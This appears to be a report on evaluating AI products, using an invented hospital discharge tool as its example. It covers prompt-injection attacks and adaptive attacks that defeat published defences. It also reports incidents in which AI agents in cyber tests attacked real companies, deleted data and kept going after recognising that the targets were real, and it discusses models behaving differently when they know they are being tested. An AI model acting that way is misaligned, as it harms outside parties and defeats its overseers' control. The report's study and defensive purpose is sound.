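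In a jailbreak, users try to make a model break its developer's rules, often to obtain harmful information, whereas the victim of a prompt injection is usually the user. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call an injection "indirect" when it arrives in outside material such as a web page, an email or a document, but they also count commands that a user types directly as prompt injection. A buyer comparing two published rates for "prompt injection" needs to know which kind each vendor tested.

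A system is most exposed to attack when it reads text from outsiders, can reach private data, and has tools that act or send information. An email assistant with all three could follow instructions in a stranger's message to look up its owner's bank statements and forward them. If it never read outside text, the stranger couldn't give it instructions. If it had no tools, it could still write something foolish, but it couldn't send the statements anywhere.

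The discharge tool reads outside text and private records but cannot send anything itself, which removes the easiest way to steal data. However, its letters leave the hospital, so a planted instruction could still change a dose or add a detail from the record that the family doctor has no reason to see.

Hostile text can also take effect later. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that it can persist in a system's stored memory or return through the output of another tool. If the discharge tool kept notes between sessions, text it read on Monday might alter a different patient's letter on Friday, and a test that ended after one letter would miss this.

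### Testing the whole system

The most developed criticism of current practice comes from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that works for the US Department of Defense. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that AI red-teamers concentrate on the model and neglect the software around it. Real attackers take the easiest route, whether or not it involves AI. Someone who wants one patient's record may do better by guessing a clinician's password than by manipulating a language model.

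They base this on a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on traditional cyber red-teaming. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, but none described agreeing terms with the system's owner, scanning the system or analysing its ordinary software weaknesses. The cyber papers covered those stages better, but none described an attack on an AI component. In the later slides *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) summarise the institute's complaint that AI red-teaming focuses narrowly on the model and lacks a connection to real-world harm.

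Published papers are an imperfect guide to what companies do. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's red team. Only 24% of those products were models, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, and the rest were apps, features, plugins and assistants. One of the team's eight lessons, reproduced in Schneier's *On Generative AI Security* (2025), is that red-teaming is not safety benchmarking. Benchmarks compare products on problems that are already documented, so they can miss new problems that a red team may find.

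Sinha and colleagues argue that somebody has to test a system's components together, because components that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination. They are responding to the objection that AI differs so much from ordinary software that it needs its own red teams and its own channels for reporting flaws. In another article, CSET points out that testing a model with prompts and testing a network for intruders require different skills, and that neither can replace the other. A hospital probably needs both kinds of expertise, whether it hires one team or two.

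A test of the discharge tool's model would measure how often the model follows instructions planted in a referral. A test of the whole system would also cover how the referral enters the record, whether a clinician can open records from another ward, where the vendor stores drafts, and whether the software check still runs when its server is overloaded.

Walsh and colleagues also tried combining red-teaming with System-Theoretic Process Analysis. In a wargame about drones guarding a base, the defenders used a security version of the method to predict attacks and choose mitigations, while the attackers used it to find the most harmful outcomes. The attackers proposed 21 attacks. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of them, and 10 were at least partly successful. One successful attack drew a drone off its route by giving it something unclear to investigate, and did not require a fault in any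 AI model.

This was a single exercise with an invented scenario, and for at least one attack, only a practical test could settle the matter. It is still a reason to let outsiders read the discharge tool's hazard log and look for omissions.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

In the easiest kind of security test, evaluators run a published list of attacks against a system and count the successes. The list soon becomes less useful because developers use the same attacks to build their defences. In an adaptive test, attackers have access to the defence and can change their approach until an attack succeeds.

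Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. For most of these, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. The researchers kept to each defence's original tests where they could, and chose the attack method they thought most likely to work. In the automated attacks, software generated an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. The researchers then checked every success by hand, because attacks can also cause the models that grade such tests to give wrong results.

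| Defence | How it is meant to work | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the text to trust, or repeat the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Train the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| Protect AI; PromptGuard; Model Armor | Have a separate detector block suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Another separate detector | 71% |
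| MELON | Run the task twice, once without the user's request, and compare the actions | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. A vendor could have published either figure honestly, but a buyer would have learned almost nothing from it about how well the defense would withstand a determined attacker.

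The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search broke 69% and the participants broke 100%. A scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, so this doesn't show that a typical person beats the software. But a hospital's real attackers also need only one success between them. The participants made 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. Both defenses therefore fail, but the totals don't show which is weaker because they depend on how many people tried.

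The rates in the table also cannot be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed. Some used older models, such as Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the percentages do not describe products built on the models of late 2026. The gap between fixed and adaptive results is more likely to last, because developers still tune defences to the attacks they know. Researchers had found the same gap years earlier in defences for image-recognition software. A vendor that moves to a newer model should therefore repeat the adaptive test instead of assuming that the new model has solved the problem.

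### Repeated attempts

A low rate per attempt can still mean a high chance that an attacker eventually succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that 100 attacks all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

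| Attempts | Chance of at least one success at 1% each | At 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | Above 99.99% | 63% |

If a mitigation cuts an attack's success rate from 1% to 0.1%, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This is a real obstacle if each attempt means posting a letter, but it barely hinders an attacker whose program can make 1,000 attempts overnight.

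Attempts are often not independent, and assuming they are can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. Suppose the 1% is an average over 100 different planted instructions, of which one always works and the others never do. An attacker who picks one at random and repeats it 100 times has only a 1% chance of success, while one who tries all 100 is certain to succeed.

Attackers who can see the results also learn from them, so their later attempts are more likely to work than their first. But the hospital may notice. If it blocks each sender after ten suspicious letters, a sender with a 1% chance per attempt has less than a 10% chance of ever succeeding, unless they return under another name. Testers can measure much of this by giving each attacker a fixed number of attempts and recording how many attackers succeed at least once.

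As with the 500 test letters that showed no leak, a clean result leaves some risk. If 300 planted instructions all fail, the true success rate for instructions of that kind could still be about 1%, and at that rate at least one of 100 attempts would probably succeed. The test sets no upper limit on the success rate for kinds of instructions that nobody tried.

### Comparing the mitigations

Ordinary software flaws usually have a fix, often a small change to the code, but Sinha and colleagues warn that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no fix. They recommend designs that stay safe when the model fails, and point out that engineers can build a secure system from insecure parts by surrounding them with the right controls.

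| Mitigation | In the discharge tool | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | The tool can open one patient's record and cannot send anything | Misuse of whatever the tool may still do, such as writing the letter |
| Separation of data from commands | Outside text cannot reach the allergy and medication lines, which software copies from the record | Changes to the free text, such as the follow-up plan |
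| Confirmation of risky actions | A clinician approves any change to a dose | Approval by someone who is busy or misled |
| Filters | A detector scans each referral for hidden instructions | Attacks worded to look harmless, and false alarms |

Limited permissions are the strongest of these defenses because they don't depend on how the model responds. Suppose planted instructions cause the model to request another patient's record in 30% of tests. If separate software refuses every such request, no record leaks. The evaluators should report both the 30% and the absence of leaks, since the 30% shows how often the attack would succeed if somebody later relaxed the permissions.

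Vendors use "separation of data from commands" to mean two different things. In the weaker version, they mark outside text and instruct or train the model to treat it as data. Spotlighting and MetaSecAlign are examples, and adaptive attacks defeated both. In the stronger version, ordinary software decides what outside text can affect, as with the copied medication list. This works only where the task allows it, because a tool that summarises a referral has to let the referral influence the summary.

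Whether a person catches an error when asked to confirm an action depends on what the request shows and how often such requests appear. A clinician is more likely to notice a wrong insulin dose if the request reads "This changes the insulin dose from 10 units to 100" than if it reads "Approve this letter?" In Biro's study, physicians often sent erroneous drafts unedited, although the errors were not designed to deceive them. A red team should plant errors that are designed to deceive.

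Filters are the easiest mitigation to add, but probably also the one most easily overrated. Nasr and colleagues found that stacking several detectors did not stop their attacks, although they consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. False alarms also limit how strict a filter can be. If the tool read one outside document for each of its 200,000 letters and the filter wrongly flagged 1% of them, staff would have about 2,000 false alarms a year to check. If only ten documents were hostile, there would be about 200 false alarms for each hostile document, even if the filter caught all ten.

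Like the software check and the signature, combined mitigations need to fail on different cases. Testers can check this by switching them off one at a time. If attacks succeed when only the filter is off, the other layers were contributing very little, and the hospital effectively has one defence rather than the four listed in its brochure.

### Reporting the result of an attack test

Tests cannot establish that a system is resistant to prompt injection. As Nasr and colleagues point out, an evaluation that finds no successful attack has only failed to show that the defence is broken. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard the testers tried, so a report has to describe the attackers as carefully as the system.

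For the discharge tool, the vendor might usefully report that four testers who knew the defences spent two weeks on version 3.2 and planted instructions in 600 referrals. It might then report that the treatment advice changed in nine of the resulting drafts (1.5%) and that none of the drafts contained another patient's data. The vendor could add that if the attempts were independent, 50 such referrals would have a 53% chance of changing at least one draft. It should also state how many of the nine drafts the clinicians caught, because they can correct a changed draft before it becomes a letter.

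The vendor would mislead readers if it published only the figure from a fixed list of attacks, averaged easy and hard attacks into one rate, or tested the bare model and attributed the result to the product. It should leave the exact wording of the nine successful instructions out of the statement while other customers are still exposed.

### When tests reached real systems

A security test can itself do harm, especially when the attacker is an AI agent. Anthropic regularly measures how well its Claude models can break into computers. In a typical exercise, the model has to find secret information on a simulated network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in some exercises the model was told it had no internet access, but it did because of a misconfiguration at an outside testing company.

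In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The review found three incidents. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth, from January, which the review had missed.

| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has published only a preliminary assessment |
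| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Continued after recognising that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The public repository removed the package after about an hour |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |

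The July review found six harmful runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusions on its own.

Anthropic's explanation changed within six weeks. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models' written reasoning treated the real systems as part of a simulation. It was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped. By September it had rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence and concluded that the models had acted recklessly and interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. When it restarted the research model from various points in its run, the model mostly kept attacking, so the reassuring ending may have been luck. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about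 what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. The early disclosure was valuable, but its account of the cause was less well supported than its account of the events.

A closed internet connection would have prevented these four incidents, but some tests deliberately leave it open. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran such a test in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations by agents that had internet access and ran with some safety filters disabled. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts were unsuccessful and AISI knew of no real-world harm. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that one likely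 contributing factor was that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet.

### What changed afterwards

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused its cyber evaluations and added software that blocks an attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers of unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of practices before resuming:

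1. Run cyber tests without internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
2. Let the model try to break out first, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sealed environment.
3. Check that the exercise has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task tends to look for one elsewhere.
4. State the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if the connection turns out to be open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
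5. Monitor the run live, and stop it if the model goes outside the agreed limits.

Anthropic then recreated parts of the incidents in simulation. In one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These rates measure misbehaviour by the models, not successful attacks on them. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The figures therefore show improvement in that exercise, but not how often the models would act this way on the real internet.

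The new blocking software reliably caught the behaviour in these tests. A different monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Anthropic already knew what it was looking for, so the results are weaker evidence of how well either system would handle an unfamiliar failure.

More cases emerged in the autumn. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions on data, among other things. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe and their impact minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for its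 internal evaluations.

A hospital might well hire a firm that uses AI agents to attack the discharge tool. Sinha and colleagues recommend that the two sides first agree on written rules of engagement covering the scope, forbidden actions, who reports what to whom, and when anyone may publish. The hospital should also give the testers a separate copy of the tool with invented patients, and check for itself that the copy cannot reach the live records, the pharmacy or outgoing mail. Otherwise, if an instruction planted by the testers works, it could end up in a real patient's letter.

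## What independent tests and use in the field have found

A vendor that tests its own product chooses the test cases, what counts as an error, and which version to test. Its figures may not hold when someone else makes those choices, or when customers use the product in ways the vendor did not plan for. Legal research tools are a well-documented example because their vendors made unusually strong claims and a university team checked them.

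### Legal research tools sold as avoiding hallucination

LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations. An executive at its rival Thomson Reuters claimed that retrieval cut hallucinations in one of its Westlaw tools "to nearly zero". In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested one LexisNexis tool and two from Thomson Reuters in spring 2024.

The researchers tested the tools with 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exams, and 70 concerned law that varied by place or had recently changed. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions publicly before running them (they had already tried one), so they could not pick the ones that made the tools fail.

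The researchers graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. An answer was incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source, and accurate if it was correct and properly sourced. Another grader regraded 48 answers without seeing the first grades, and the two sets of grades agreed with a kappa of 0.77. The last column below is calculated from the published shares.

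| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, ignoring incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's tool all hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. Ask Practical Law AI appears as safe as Lexis+ AI in the fourth column only because it didn't fully answer most questions. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and the extra length probably raised its hallucination rate.

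Many of the errors involved real cases. Westlaw's tool stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court, which no state court can do on a question of federal law. When asked about the opinions of a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI described a real case that another judge had decided. A link to that case would satisfy a narrow definition of "hallucination-free citation", but a lawyer who relied on the answer would still be wrong.

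One mitigation may have made errors harder to find. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool removes citations to overruled cases after the model writes its answer. If so, the false rule stays in the text, and the reader loses the best clue that it is out of date.

### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study tested only one Thomson Reuters tool, Ask Practical Law AI. In Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, the company objected that this tool was not meant for researching statutes and cases, and that AI-Assisted Research was the right tool for that. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the researchers had quoted the "nearly zero" remark without mentioning that it was about a product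 they had not tested.

Both points were fair, but Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access to AI-Assisted Research three times. The company gave them access after they published, and the tool it had recommended hallucinated about twice as often as the one it had called unsuitable.

Thomson Reuters then objected that some of the questions were of types it rarely or never saw from customers. In its own tests on hundreds of real-world questions, accuracy was about 90%. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a senior lawyer settled disagreements.

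The 2024 preprint of *Hallucination-Free?* addresses this kind of objection. The researchers made the questions hard because lawyers need research most on hard questions, and because the vendors' claims made no exception for them. They were testing whether retrieval had solved hallucination, not estimating how often it happens in everyday use. That rate depends on what customers normally ask, which only the vendors know.

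The two accuracy figures could both be right for the questions each was based on. But Thomson Reuters published its 90% figure without the questions or a definition of accuracy, so outsiders cannot check it. Even 90% accuracy would support the claim of "nearly zero" hallucinations only if most of the remaining 10% were other kinds of errors.

In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis explained that it had promised "not perfection" but hallucination-free linked citations. It also claimed in the full headline that its product was more than three times as accurate as the Thomson Reuters product. This was true of Ask Practical Law AI, but a buyer would also want to know that 35% of the LexisNexis answers were not accurate.

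### Tests of newer legal tools

The products have changed since then. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the study predates LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and the August 2025 release of Westlaw's CoCounsel. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) finds that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly, and that each one covers particular tools on particular tasks at one point in time.

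*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), which shares a senior author with the first study, is the closest thing to a retest. It tested tools for comparing state laws on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. Westlaw's tool got 58% right and Lexis+ AI got 64%, while always answering "yes" would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool answered "yes" too often, finding 91% of the laws that existed but getting half of its "yes" answers wrong, whereas Lexis+ AI answered "no" too often and found only 29% of the laws.

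There are reasons to be cautious about these scores. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the context. The answer key, which came from government lawyers, was also incomplete. The researchers checked 181 apparent false alarms from STARA, a research tool that some of the researchers had helped to build, and found that 135 were laws the lawyers had missed. Correcting for such gaps raised STARA's score from 83% to 92%. The researchers did not fully correct the commercial tools' scores, so the fair comparison is with STARA's uncorrected 83%. In a smaller check, 3 of 8 apparent false alarms from Lexis+ AI turned out to be correct, as did 5 of 47 from Westlaw's tool.

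Other results are better for AI. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that three specialist tools and ChatGPT scored 79% to 81% for accuracy on 210 legal research questions, compared with 71% for lawyers. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis chose not to take part, and a third large vendor, vLex, withdrew before publication, saying the benchmark was not designed for enterprise tools. Whatever vLex's reasons, letting vendors withdraw before publication will tend to skew the published results toward products whose vendors were content to be included.

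The newer tools can still fail in practice. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit examined two briefs that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel. Every authority they cited was real, but the briefs contained three invented quotations and misdescribed two decisions. The lawyer had spent six hours working on the first draft without catching the errors. The court removed him from the case and refused to pay him for the appeal. One case cannot show how often CoCounsel makes such mistakes.

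### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. When outside researchers tested the model, its AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. AUC here is the chance that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without, and guessing would give 0.5.

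*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several reasons for the poor results, including the model's use of antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so the model's predictions partly reflected what doctors already suspected.

Epic released a second version in 2022 and reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, similar to Epic's figures. The original version scored 0.65 to 0.84 in the same four systems.

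The AUC does not show how many alerts are false. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of patients with sepsis, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had it. At the health system with the best AUC (0.92), 20% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 26% at a system with an AUC of 0.85, because sepsis was much rarer among the first system's patients.

The right alert level also varied, from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, although each site had tuned the model to its own patients. A hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or give its staff too many alerts. The researchers also followed Epic's advice to exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count. The results therefore do not apply to these patients, who made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases.

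More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025. If one of them claimed that outside researchers had validated "Epic's sepsis model", it would be citing results for a product it did not use.

### AI scribes in clinics

An ambient scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. Thirty-one physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit.

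| Error in the draft | Notes affected | Notes with a serious error of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

An accidental inclusion was something said in the visit that the scribe recorded wrongly, for example by listing a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Many evaluators would also call this a hallucination, since the conversation doesn't support it. Counting both types would put the hallucination rate between 11.5% and 20.8% of notes, depending on how many notes had both.

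Nineteen notes (5.3%) had an error that a physician considered a serious risk if nobody corrected it. At that rate, the 7,545 drafts would have included about 400 such notes. But the physicians were volunteers who rated their own notes, and most rated fewer than the 20 they were asked for. If they skipped the test on busy days, for instance, the sample would underrepresent hurried consultations.

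The physicians probably also missed errors. Asgari's annotators compared notes with transcripts and found 3.8 omissions per note, so most notes must have had at least one unless the omissions were concentrated in a minority of notes. In the pilot, physicians reported omissions in only 18% of notes. The pilot's newer product may explain some of the difference, but the method probably explains more, because the physicians worked from memory and counted as omissions only things they would have written themselves.

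Nobody measured how many serious errors remained in the signed notes. The vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes, of which 143 (14.9%) were not edited. This does not prove that review was careless, because two thirds of the rated drafts had no reported problem.

### Answers to questions about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, covers a different use but is one of the largest outside tests of AI products. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four assistants 30 questions about the news and evaluated 2,709 answers.

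Reviewers rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, context, and whether it added a judgement that the cited source did not contain. For each criterion they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". They found significant issues on at least one criterion in 45% of answers.

The 45% figure counts answers with a significant problem of any kind. Sourcing problems, which include giving no source at all, were the most common and affected 31% of answers. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly with sourcing, while the other three products averaged about 34%. The 45% figure therefore overstates how often the answers were inaccurate and how often most of the products had significant problems.

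The study has limits. The journalists told the assistants to use their own broadcaster's material where possible, which few ordinary users would do. They also work for organisations in dispute with AI companies over the use of their content, so they may have judged the answers strictly. But they know their own reporting well enough to notice a distorted quotation that most readers would miss.

### Why the results differ

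The choice of test cases can change a result more than the choice of product. Excluding sourcing problems, the news assistants had significant problems in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, but only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A developer could get either figure from the same assistant by choosing the questions. The choice of test cases can also skew a result by accident, as when Workado's AI-text detector scored far below its advertised accuracy on a retest.

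Products also change between tests, and sometimes during them. Magesh and colleagues noticed Lexis+ AI's answers changing while they were testing it. The BBC's journalists found significant problems in 51% of answers in their first study and 37% in their second, a few months later. None of these figures describes the assistants of late 2026. Improvement on a published test may also come from fixes for those particular questions, as with published lists of attacks.

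Results also depend on how people use a tool. When Afane and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all fifty, half of 24 answers changed and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. In the scribe pilot, one physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words in a draft and another changed 69.3%. A hospital that buys the discharge tool can therefore get worse letters than the vendor's test site, even with the same model and similar patients.

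A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's simulated cyber exercise may have overstated the danger, because the newer models acted harmfully only after identifying it as a simulation. A test would understate the danger if the model were more careful when it knew it was being observed.

If the model in the discharge tool recognises that it is being tested, this probably matters more for planted instructions than for misread allergies, because the model may ignore an instruction that looks like part of a test. Evaluators can make recognition less likely by using anonymised real records instead of tidy invented ones with obviously fake names. They can also compare the error rate in the test with that in a sample of live letters. Searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested will reveal some cases, but a model can recognise a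 test without writing that down.

### What incident reports can and cannot show

An incident report describes something that went wrong in real use. It can reveal a hazard that nobody had thought of, but it is a poor basis for estimating an error rate.

Afane and colleagues note that more than 400 court cases worldwide have involved citations or statutes invented by AI, and that most reported incidents seem to come from consumer chatbots rather than legal research platforms. This does not show that the platforms are safer, partly because nobody knows how often people use each kind of tool. Far more people may use the chatbots, or judges may find an invented case more easily than a real case that does not support the argument. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reported often getting the second kind of error from the Westlaw and Lexis tools.

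People also fail to report many of the errors they see. Suppose a hospital sends out 10 letters a year that list a wrong allergy, and family doctors report one in five, so the hospital hears of two. If it then prints a reporting address on every letter and doctors report three in five, reports triple to six although the number of wrong letters has not changed. Managers who judged safety by the number of reports would have a reason to remove the address.

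Reviewing a random sample of live letters avoids both problems, but reviewers miss errors too. Two reviewers who work separately can estimate how many. If the first finds n₁ errors, the second finds n₂ and m of these are the same, the estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one reviewer finds 30 errors and a second finds 24, with 18 in common. The second found 60% of the errors the first found, so the 24 are probably about 60% of the total, which would be about 40. Together they found 36, which leaves about four that neither found. This estimate assumes that one reviewer's chance of finding an error does not depend on whether the other found it. If some errors are hard for everyone to find, such as an allergy buried in a scanned chart, the true total is higher.

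The vendor could truthfully publish that it received four reports of wrong allergies in 200,000 letters over a year, if it also explained who can report errors and how. It should not present this as "an error rate of 0.002%". A claim of "no reported patient harm" is even weaker if patients don't know that an AI wrote the letter.

### Letting outsiders report flaws

Outsiders found many of the problems described above, often without the vendor's help. LexisNexis's terms of use prohibit automated queries, for example, so the Stanford team had to paste in its questions by hand.

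Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) summarises the case that Shayne Longpre and colleagues make for better channels. Developers mostly rely on their own teams and approved contractors, who cannot foresee everything that millions of users will encounter. An outsider who finds a flaw can email the developer and perhaps hear nothing, or post it on social media, and neither gets it fixed reliably. Longpre and colleagues propose three changes:

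1. A standard report form, with rules for good-faith testing. Testers must not harm users, must protect privacy and must report responsibly.
2. Legal and technical protection for people who follow those rules, so that a company does not sue them or close their accounts.
3. A coordination centre that passes reports to every affected developer and tracks the response. This matters because systems with similar training data or designs often share flaws.

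All three follow the model of software security, where companies once resisted such reports and some now pay for them. The comparison is only partly reassuring because a security researcher can usually demonstrate a software bug on demand, while a hallucination may appear once in 1,000 drafts, and people may disagree about whether it is an error.

Developers have reasons to be cautious. A promise not to sue could protect an attacker who poses as a researcher, and a published report could spread a working attack before anyone has a defence. Sorting weak or duplicate reports takes staff time. Outsiders may also test a product on tasks it was not built for, as Thomson Reuters complained. The good-faith rules and the form would help with some of this, but developers and outside testers would still need to agree on how much time to allow for fixing a flaw before the finder may publish it.

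Outside researchers could examine the discharge tool on a separate copy, as a red team would. But the family doctor and the patient are the most likely to spot a wrong allergy, and they see only the letter. The letter would need to include an address for reporting errors and the tool's version number. The hospital would also have to keep the original draft, or nobody could tell whether the model or the clinician had introduced the mistake.

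## Enforcement cases over accuracy and safety claims

A patient who notices a wrong allergy can report it to the hospital, but a public authority can demand the evidence behind the vendor's advertising. US authorities can already do this under ordinary consumer protection law because, as the privacy group EPIC points out, no law exempts AI.

How much a case proves depends on how far it has gone. A complaint contains one side's allegations. In a settlement, the two sides agree on what the company will do, and the company often admits nothing. Only a court or tribunal that has heard both sides can find that a statement was deceptive. Of the five cases discussed here, two ended in settlements. States filed the other three in 2026, and news reports from mid-November mention no ruling in any of them.

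### Pieces Technologies and the rate of 1 in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, based in Dallas, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment. This software is the closest real counterpart to the invented discharge tool. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the software had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, by the company's count. Pieces advertised that fewer than 0.001% of its outputs contained "critical" hallucinations and that its "severe hallucination rate" was below 1 in 100,000.

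These rates are the same, since 0.001% is 1 in 100,000, and they are hard to interpret unless the company defines what counts as one output. If the rate was per summary, 5.4 million summaries would contain fewer than 54 severe hallucinations. If it was per sentence, and the summaries averaged 29 sentences like the notes in Asgari's study, they would contain fewer than about 1,570.

The definition of "severe" matters even more. Suppose clinicians find 200 hallucinations in 100,000 drafts, and 50 of those hallucinations could change a patient's treatment and one could kill. A vendor could truthfully report a rate of 1 in 500, 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 100,000, depending on which errors it counts. Establishing a rate as low as the one Pieces advertised also takes a very large sample, whatever the definition.

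The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated Pieces under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time. Paxton's office alleged that the advertised metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the products' accuracy and safety. The allegation does not establish what the true rate was.

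Pieces denied any wrongdoing and maintained that it had reported its hallucination rate accurately. In a statement to The HIPAA Journal (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*), it said the state had misrepresented the agreement in its press release, because the agreement concerned only hallucination rates and did not mention the safety of its products. It also said it had used an independently developed severity scale because the industry had no common scale for hallucinations in summaries of hospital care.

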